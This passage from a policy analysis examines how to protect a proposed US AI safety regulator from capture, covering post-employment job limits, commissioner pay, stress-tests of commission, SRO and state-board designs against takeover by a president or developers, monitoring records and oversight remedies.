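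Congress could also extend an existing rule to catch favours earlier. Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law, already makes officials step back from cases about a company while they are negotiating a job with it, and senior officials must report such talks within three business days. These rules don't cover the period before talks begin, when both sides may already know what they want. An AI regulator could ask developers to report every approach they make to its commissioners and staff about jobs, including informal ones. It could then publish the reports after a delay.

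### What state limits did to utility commissioners

*What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) is the most direct test of such limits on commissioners. States passed laws restricting officials' later jobs at different times, so the paper compares electricity prices in states that had just passed one with prices in states that hadn't, using data from 1960 to 1996. Since the laws covered public employees in general, states probably didn't pass them because of electricity prices.

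Prices for industrial customers were 5% to 9% lower in the first four years after a law passed, and then the effect disappeared. The laws made no clear difference to household or commercial prices. Even the temporary effect may be smaller, because the estimates for the years just before the laws are also negative, at about 3% to 4%, though not statistically significant. Measured from the year before a law passed, the fall is one to five percentage points.

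Law and Long suggest that utilities may have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign money and heavier lobbying, or that regulators eventually had to let companies recover rising costs. Industrial customers may also have gained influence, because the laws didn't stop them from hiring former regulators. An AI law that covered only frontier developers would likewise leave cloud companies, chipmakers and venture capital firms free to hire former regulators.

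The laws also seem to have changed who served. Among 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005, those barred from later working on their old cases served about three years less than the others (the average was 6.6 years). They were also about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private job. In *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners*, Law and Long (2011) found that commissioners in states with these laws had less expertise. The sample is small, and states with such laws may differ in other ways. Still, a regulator that already struggles to find experts should take the risk of losing expertise seriously.

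Duchin and Wang cite a 2022 paper by Joseph Kalmenovitz and colleagues, which found that SEC lawyers brought more enforcement actions once they came under stricter limits on the jobs they could take after leaving. This suggests that the prospect of such a job had been holding some of them back, an effect the SEC trial study could not detect.

Some regulators want much tougher limits. Sheila Bair, who ran the agency that insures US bank deposits, called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. For an AI commissioner, such a ban would cover every frontier developer. Lucca and colleagues doubt that the revolving door is the main cause of weak regulation, and they show that regulators already struggle to keep staff. Of the people who became bank regulators in 1988, 88% stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started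 two decades later. Better-educated regulators left sooner.

### How much a two-year wait takes away

A short wait before a commissioner can join a developer removes little of the reward. Suppose she has ten years left to work, and a developer would pay her $800,000 a year more than anyone else. Over those ten years, the job would earn her an extra $8 million. A two-year bar would cut that by $1.6 million, or a fifth, so her hope of getting the job could still make her less willing to report a bad test result.

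A delay also has effects that the sum leaves out. The developer can't put its promise in writing without committing a crime, and its managers may have changed two years later. The official's contacts and inside knowledge will also be out of date by then. Emery and Faccio found that firms became more likely to win federal contracts after they appointed a former official who had left her agency within the previous two years. They attribute this to the officials' knowledge, which is a reason to choose a two-year delay over a one-year delay. But their evidence is about federal contracts, which differ from safety rules.

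The bar should cover consulting, board seats and promises of shares as well as jobs. Congress should set fines for both the developer and the former commissioner if they break it. Because there are so few developers, an agency could easily check who had joined them.

### Closing the pay gap

The 2026 federal pay scale sets salaries for SEC and FTC members at about $197,000 a year, though Congress has often kept political appointees' actual pay below the scale. At a salary of $200,000, an engineer who had been earning Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year would give up about $4 million over a five-year term. If she then had to spend two more years outside the industry on a similar salary, the loss would reach $5.6 million.

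Some candidates don't face this gap, such as a professor who earns $200,000 and plans to return to her university. Low pay and a long unpaid bar would therefore favour academics, people near retirement and people who are already rich, including those who made their money at a developer. These groups may include excellent commissioners, but a young engineer without savings would rarely apply.

Congress could pay former commissioners while they wait, as some employers do with staff who agree not to join a rival. The table compares the cost, if one of the five commissioners leaves each year, with a $200 million staff budget, enough for 200 engineers.

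| Pay during a two-year bar | Cost for one commissioner | Cost when all five have left | Yearly cost | Share of a $200 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 a year | $400,000 | $2 million | $400,000 | 0.2% |
| $1 million a year | $2 million | $10 million | $2 million | 1% |

Even the generous version costs little compared with what a developer could gain from one favourable vote. Early departures would raise the yearly cost and let someone collect $2 million for a few months' work. The law could prevent this by making commissioners earn the leave in proportion to their time served. A commissioner dismissed by the president should still get all of it, so that he couldn't threaten her income as well as her job. A president might dismiss a friend to give her the money, but the sum is too small for that to be a serious problem.

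Congress could instead raise the salary. Paying five commissioners $1 million each would cost an extra $4 million a year, or 2% of the same budget. Each would earn two and a half times as much as the president. That sounds politically impossible, but the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, pays its chief executive many times the president's salary. The larger objection is that higher pay, while making a commissioner less dependent on developers, would make her more dependent on the White House, because she would lose more if the president dismissed her. Paid leave avoids this problem because she keeps it no matter who ends her term.

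Paying staff as generously would be too expensive. If a quarter of the 200 engineers left each year and each received $1 million for a year's wait, the payments would total $50 million, a quarter of the budget. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that closing off later jobs could deter talented people from becoming examiners, and that the hope of such jobs may make examiners work harder.

The bank examiners' rule is a better fit for testers. For one year after leaving, a tester could not join a company whose models she had recently tested, but she could join any other. The regulator could further reduce the temptation to go easy on a possible employer by rotating testers between companies and having a second tester, chosen at random, repeat some of the work. The rule would cost a tester little if she had tested only one developer's models in her last year and received half pay while she waited to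 join it. The regulator's cost would depend on how many testers wanted to join a developer whose models they had recently tested. If one in five of the 50 who left each year did, half pay for those ten would cost $5 million a year.

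## Test a finished design against three attempts at control

A bill can include a sensible party cap, strict limits on later jobs and a careful shortlisting procedure, and still let one person take over the regulator in a day. Drafters can find gaps like this by reading the finished bill as someone who wanted control would. Other methods of comparing AI bills don't test for such gaps. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores proposals by how strongly they emphasise five goals, including safety, national security and antitrust, and doesn't try to judge whether a policy would work. A bill could score well on safety even if the president could dismiss everyone who enforced it.

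### How to run the test

For each seat, the tester first writes down who fills it, who can dismiss its holder, when the term ends and what happens while it is empty. The tester then adds the number of votes the regulator needs to act. Most drafts leave some of these points open, so the tester has to choose an interpretation, record it and then try the one that would most help someone trying to control the regulator.

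The next step is to decide what the attacker wants. A majority lets him pass rules and approve models. A blocking vote only lets him stop the regulator from acting, but that is enough for a developer that may release models unless the regulator objects. Control of the shortlist gives him no votes at first, but it lets him decide who will hold the seats in a few years.

The next task is to count the steps and months each attempt would take. A step is a decision that the attacker makes or has to get from someone else, such as a Senate confirmation. Several dismissals on one day count as one step, while decisions about seats that open at different times count separately. The months are the shortest time the rules allow. Some steps are much harder than others, as persuading the Senate is compared with signing a letter, so the count can reveal weak points but can't predict whether an attempt would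 succeed. It also covers only attempts to gain control by changing who holds the seats. A company that wins over sitting members needs none of these steps, and only the rules on conflicts of interest and later jobs protect against that.

The results for three designs depend on these assumptions:

- ControlAI's federal commission has five seats, at most three members from one party, a fixed quorum of three and five-year terms, one of which ends each year. The president starts with two allies and three opponents. A friendly Senate confirms a nominee in three months.
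- Thomas's SRO board has five governors elected by developers and eight independent ones, all with evenly staggered five-year terms, so an independent seat opens every seven and a half months. A motion needs a majority of the governors in office. Seven developers each have one vote for every industry seat.
- On a state board modelled on California's privacy agency, the governor fills two seats, and the attorney general, the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee fill one each.

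In all three designs, members leave when their terms end and nobody resigns early. ControlAI leaves the seats, terms and quorum open, so a drafter could choose different figures. Three months for a confirmation is a guess. Devins and Lewis found that the Senate confirmed each of Ronald Reagan's first five new commissioners in under a month, but took more than four months on average to confirm sitting commissioners he renominated. The division of seats in the state design comes from Justia's *Section 1798.199.10* (2022), and each official's power to replace a member at will comes from FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2025).

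| Who wants control | Design | Majority | Blocking vote | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Federal commission | 3 steps, 3 months | 1 step, 1 day | Already his |
| President | SRO board | 9 steps, 45–53 months | 2 steps, days | 2 steps, days (veto only) |
| President | State board | Not possible | 3 steps, over 6 months, through a federal law | Not possible |
| Developers together | Federal commission | 6 steps, 24–36 months | 3 steps, 24–36 months | 1 step per seat |
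| Developers together | SRO board | 4 steps, 23–30 months | 3 steps, 15–23 months | Veto from the first day |
| Developers together | State board | 2 steps, days | 2 steps, days | No list; officials choose directly |
| Dominant developer | Federal commission | 6 steps, 24–36 months | 3 steps, 24–36 months | 1 step per seat |
| Dominant developer | SRO board | 9 steps, 48–66 months | 8 steps, 48–60 months | 3 steps, 24–36 months (veto only) |
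| Dominant developer | State board | 2 steps, days | 2 steps, days | No list; officials choose directly |

### A president who dismisses members and leaves seats empty

A president could gain a majority most quickly on the federal commission. He could dismiss his three opponents and nominate one more ally, which would give him three votes once the Senate confirmed that person. Under the FTC's quorum rule, his two existing allies could act on the day of the dismissals. With a hostile Senate, like the one that takes office in January 2027, he could stop the commission's work but not direct it.

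A fixed quorum may fail too. Piper's *Dismantling Independence* describes how Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the five-seat Consumer Product Safety Commission in May 2025, and how one of the two Republicans later resigned. The remaining member, Peter Feldman, then ran the agency alone under a delegation of its full decision-making power. An AI law should therefore bar commissioners from delegating anything except emergency orders.

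Before the *Slaughter* ruling, Piper counted 16 Democrats whom Trump had dismissed or tried to dismiss from 11 party-balanced bodies. Over the same period the Senate confirmed 12 new Republicans and no Democrats. In March 2025 a reporter asked whether Trump would appoint Democrats to independent commissions, and his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, answered "No", according to The Washington Times (2025).

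The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants a five-member AI commission and thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could protect its members from dismissal. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he suggests that the president could instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause, though he concedes that nobody could enforce this. The promise would add no steps to the count, but breaking it would hurt the president politically, and senators could ask for it before confirming anyone.

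A president can block the SRO board's rules much faster than he can take over the board. He can't dismiss the governors, but he can replace the head of the supervising agency, which must approve every rule. To seat seven governors he liked, he would have to veto candidates until the nominating committee offered acceptable ones, and the seventh independent seat would not open for about four years. Thomas would let the supervisor edit rules only on listed subjects and would require it to give reasons that a court could review. These limits would do little if the supervisor refused to approve a rule.

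A supervising agency can also take work away from an SRO, as the SEC proposed to do in November with the Consolidated Audit Trail. Exchanges and brokers would report directly to the SEC or its designee, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. A president could use the same method to take model testing away from an SRO that had embarrassed him.

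The state board is out of a president's reach unless Congress overrides it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a proposal to block state laws on how developers build models for three years, or longer if Congress renews the block. The proposal appeared in a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, and by mid-September no part of the package had reached the House floor. One sponsor hoped for a vote in December, so a first vote would take about six months at the soonest. This route may also be closing. According to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues, Representative Trahan is reworking her bill to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

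A governor is a more likely threat to a state board, because he or she needs only one other appointing official for a majority. That official may be easy to persuade if one party holds all the appointing offices, as in California.

### Frontier developers acting together

Developers would find the state board easiest to capture. If they persuaded the governor and one other official, those two could replace three members by letter, with no hearing or confirmation vote. The officials might not need to replace anyone. In 2025, California's board narrowed its draft rules after the governor and legislators objected.

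California's board has been more stable than the table suggests. Jennifer Urban, Governor Newsom's choice as chair, joined the first board in March 2021, according to CalChamber's *California Officials Announce Appointments to California Privacy Protection Agency Board* (2021). The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) shows that she was still chair five years later. The Speaker's single seat has turned over faster. Robert Rivas gave it to Brandie Nonnecke, the head of a university policy lab, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*. By January 2026 he had appointed Nicole Ozer, according to CalPrivacy's *Assembly Speaker's Office Appoints Nicole Ozer to the CPPA Board* (2026). Members leave for many reasons, so the change isn't evidence of pressure.

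Capturing the federal commission takes longer because terms end one at a time. Developers would need the president to nominate three allies and the Senate to confirm them. A friendly president could cut the wait from two or three years to a few months by dismissing the sitting members. To block the commission instead, developers could persuade a Senate committee chair to hold no confirmation hearings until three seats were empty.

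From the first day, industry governors on Thomas's board can veto candidates for independent seats. If three of the five refused every candidate, four independent seats would be empty within two and a half years and industry would have a five-to-four majority. The by-laws could stop industry from passing a rule alone by requiring seven votes for any motion, however many governors were in office. But industry could then block a rule after only two vacancies, because the six remaining independents would be one vote short.

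Giving other industries some of the five seats could also weaken the developers' veto. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the Treasury-backed plan was meant to satisfy Wall Street firms that wanted to limit AI's cybersecurity risks, as well as Silicon Valley. Banks would suffer from a model that helped hackers, so their governors might approve a strict candidate whom developers disliked. The banks would need three seats to approve a candidate without any developer's support, because if they held only two, the three remaining developers could still refuse everyone.

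### One dominant developer acting against its rivals

A dominant developer would have to win over as many members of the federal commission and the state board as the whole industry would, and its rivals would lobby against it. But it may not need a majority there. ControlAI would let the president choose the chair, and if the chair appointed the head of testing, the company would need to win over only two people to get tests that suited its methods. ControlAI's AI Security Board can't be tested against any of the three attempts until someone decides who appoints it.

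Thomas's board is best at resisting control by a dominant developer. The company and three allies could win every industry seat, but with one seat opening each year this would take four to five years, and they would still have to keep independents off the board. It would be quicker to reduce the number of developers that can vote. Thomas would begin with those that maintain a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations (a measure of computing power used), and the supervising agency would update the threshold. If the agency raised it until only three developers qualified, the dominant one would need only one ally to win every industry seat. The higher threshold would also free its smaller rivals from the rules, so a company that wanted the rules to burden those rivals would have to weigh that against the voting power it gained.

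In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, an earlier version of his plan, Thomas (2026) gave every firm a seat, so no alliance could have taken a rival's seat. He named strong independent directors, whistleblower protection and a supervising agency willing to intervene as ways to limit the power of so few firms.

Drafters should also apply all three tests to the choice of the regulator's first leaders. Thomas's procedure can't choose the first independent governors, because it requires the approval of sitting ones. He suggests that the law either name the first governors or set up a selection committee drawn from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politicians. Whoever dominated that committee would choose eight governors who would then have a say over their own successors. Devins and Lewis write that a president and a congressional majority who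 fear losing power can use the first appointments to a commission to protect their policies for years.

### How protection against one threat can help another

The fixed quorum of three stops a president from running the commission with two loyalists. But if two of the five seats are empty, any one of the three remaining members can halt the commission by staying away. Developers could then block every decision by winning over a single commissioner, one or two years after persuading the Senate to stop confirming nominees. Lowering the quorum to two would remove that power but again let a president run the commission with two loyalists. A penalty for members who miss votes without a reason would be a better fix.

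Job security involves a similar trade-off. If a state allowed dismissal only for cause and staggered the board's five-year terms, a governor and one ally would need two to five years to replace three members, depending on the order in which the terms ended. That would protect the board from developers who had persuaded the governor, but it would also prevent a good governor from quickly removing a member who had sold her vote, unless he could prove it.

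Thomas's board is the hardest case, because only the board can remove its members. If developers won over two of the eight independents, they would have seven of the 13 votes, and no outsider could remove them. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency enforce the rules directly and sanction an SRO that neglected its duty. But a president could also use those powers to punish a company.

The law could limit the damage by letting either body restrict a model and neither lift the other's restriction. Anyone who wanted a dangerous model released would then have to control both the SRO and its supervisor. A president could still block a safe model made by a company he disliked, so this arrangement would need a short deadline for appeals to court. It suits drafters who worry more about lax decisions than about vindictive ones.

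### What to watch once the regulator is running

A design that passes these tests can still fail later, and capture is rarely obvious. Six kinds of record can give early warning if the regulator has to publish them every few months.

| Record | Pattern that should prompt questions | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | One party's seats stay empty while the other's are full | Party leaders were slow to suggest names |
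| Ethics waivers | Most of them concern the same developer | Many experts once worked there |
| Recusals | Members with ties never step aside, or so many do that the quorum fails | Their former employers had no cases that year |
| Dissents | They stop suddenly | The cases were easy |
| Destinations of leavers | Testers join a developer whose models they recently passed | Few other companies need their skills |
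| Enforcement by firm | One developer has few penalties for the number of tests | Its models are safer |

Innocent explanations for an empty minority-party seat are often true. In 2018 the Senate confirmed a Republican SEC commissioner without the usual Democratic partner because the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had been slow to send the White House a name, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors executive-branch appointments. The SEC then had only one Democrat for six months in 2019. A pattern across agencies is harder to excuse. The Revolving Door Project listed seven agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that each lacked a minority-party member while every majority seat was full. One Democratic seat at the agency that insures bank deposits had been empty for more than two years.

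Dissents should be reported together with the number of members from each party, because dissents can stop when the dissenters leave. In her speech *The Rubble And The Rebuild*, Crenshaw (2025), the SEC's last Democrat, described her voice as one of "ubiquitous dissent". She objected that the commission was undoing its predecessor's work without a single formal rulemaking open to public comment. She left the next month. Anyone counting only Democratic dissents would have mistaken her departure for the end of the conflict.

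Early departures should also be compared with how long commissioners usually stay. By the 2000s commissioners were staying almost to the end of their terms, but Feinstein and Zaring (2024) describe a more recent trend toward shorter service among members other than the chair, as chairs and staff gained power at their expense. If members of an AI commission left early, drafters should first check whether those members had any real work to do.

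Enforcement totals are of little use unless the regulator breaks them down by company. The SEC brought about 90 actions against investment advisers and their representatives in the 2025 financial year, down from 130 the year before, according to law firm figures in The Daily Upside. The fall could reflect leniency or the SEC's loss of staff. For an AI regulator, the useful figures would be the numbers of tests, problems found and penalties for each developer.

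### Why vote counts detect bias too slowly

Journalists and senators may want to compare how commissioners with industry ties vote with how their colleagues do. With a small commission, they would wait years for an answer. Suppose members with ties vote for the company 60% of the time and members without ties 50%. The number of votes needed from each group to detect the difference is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

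where p₁ and p₂ are the two voting rates. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% (the significance level), and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference (the power). Here the sum is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 votes per group.

Suppose also that six developers each bring three models a year to a vote and that two of the five commissioners have ties. Those two cast 36 votes a year between them.

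| Rate for members with ties | Rate for other members | Votes needed per group | Years of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 385 | 10.7 |
| 70% | 50% | 91 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 50% | 36 | 1 |

Only blatant bias would show up within one commissioner's term. These figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that votes are independent, but commissioners who vote on the same model see the same evidence and hear each other's arguments. The study that found a pattern among the FDA's drug advisers used 15,739 votes. A lack of statistically significant bias in an AI commission's early years would therefore be very weak evidence that it was fair. Critics also couldn't prove bias from a handful of votes.

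Repeating a test is more useful because a single case can reveal a problem. If a randomly chosen second tester finds a danger that the first tester missed, an investigator can compare their notes the same week. Honest testers also miss things, so a discrepancy justifies an investigation but doesn't prove misconduct.

### Remedies after appointment

An inspector general investigates misconduct inside an agency and can demand documents and interview staff, so the office is the natural place to send a suspicious test result. The office's weakness is how its head is chosen and dismissed. At the SEC, the commissioners choose their own inspector general. At larger agencies, the president can dismiss the inspector general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Congress could instead have the Government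 Accountability Office audit an AI regulator, since that office works for Congress and the president can't dismiss its head. For an SRO, the law would have to give the auditors access to its files.

Courts are better at correcting harsh decisions than lenient ones. A developer that loses a licence can sue, and so can a rival harmed by a biased rule, which makes lawsuits a useful check on a dominant developer. When a regulator is lenient with everyone, often nobody has suffered a direct enough injury to sue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Congress can reduce this gap by setting deadlines for the regulator's duties, such as testing every model above the threshold within 60 days, because a court can order an agency to meet a deadline.

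Developers can also use the courts. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and opposes copying it for AI. If judges accepted that argument about an AI SRO, developers could achieve with one lawsuit what the table shows taking years.

Congress can hold hearings, cut budgets, refuse confirmations and rewrite the law. Hearings alone may change little. *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (ThinkAdvisor, 2026) reports that witnesses at a House hearing in March 2026 generally wanted FINRA to stay independent but under stronger SEC oversight, and that an investor advocate called its rule overhaul a path towards appeasing the industry. Eight months later, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones. An AI law could require the SRO to notify Congress six months before any change to its board,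 giving legislators time to stop it.

Reviews also tend not to happen unless the law sets a date. Texas has reviewed its agencies on a 12-year cycle since the late 1970s, and an agency closes if the legislature doesn't renew it. Automatic closure would be dangerous for an AI safety regulator, since developers could get rid of it just by delaying the renewal bill. Congress should instead put the expiry date on provisions that help those who might seek control, such as industry's seats or a block on state laws, and leave the safety powers in force. The Government Accountability Office could repeat the three tests every four years, and sooner if two seats stayed empty for six months or one developer received several waivers. If Congress ignored the GAO's report, industry's seats would lapse and the regulator would continue without them.
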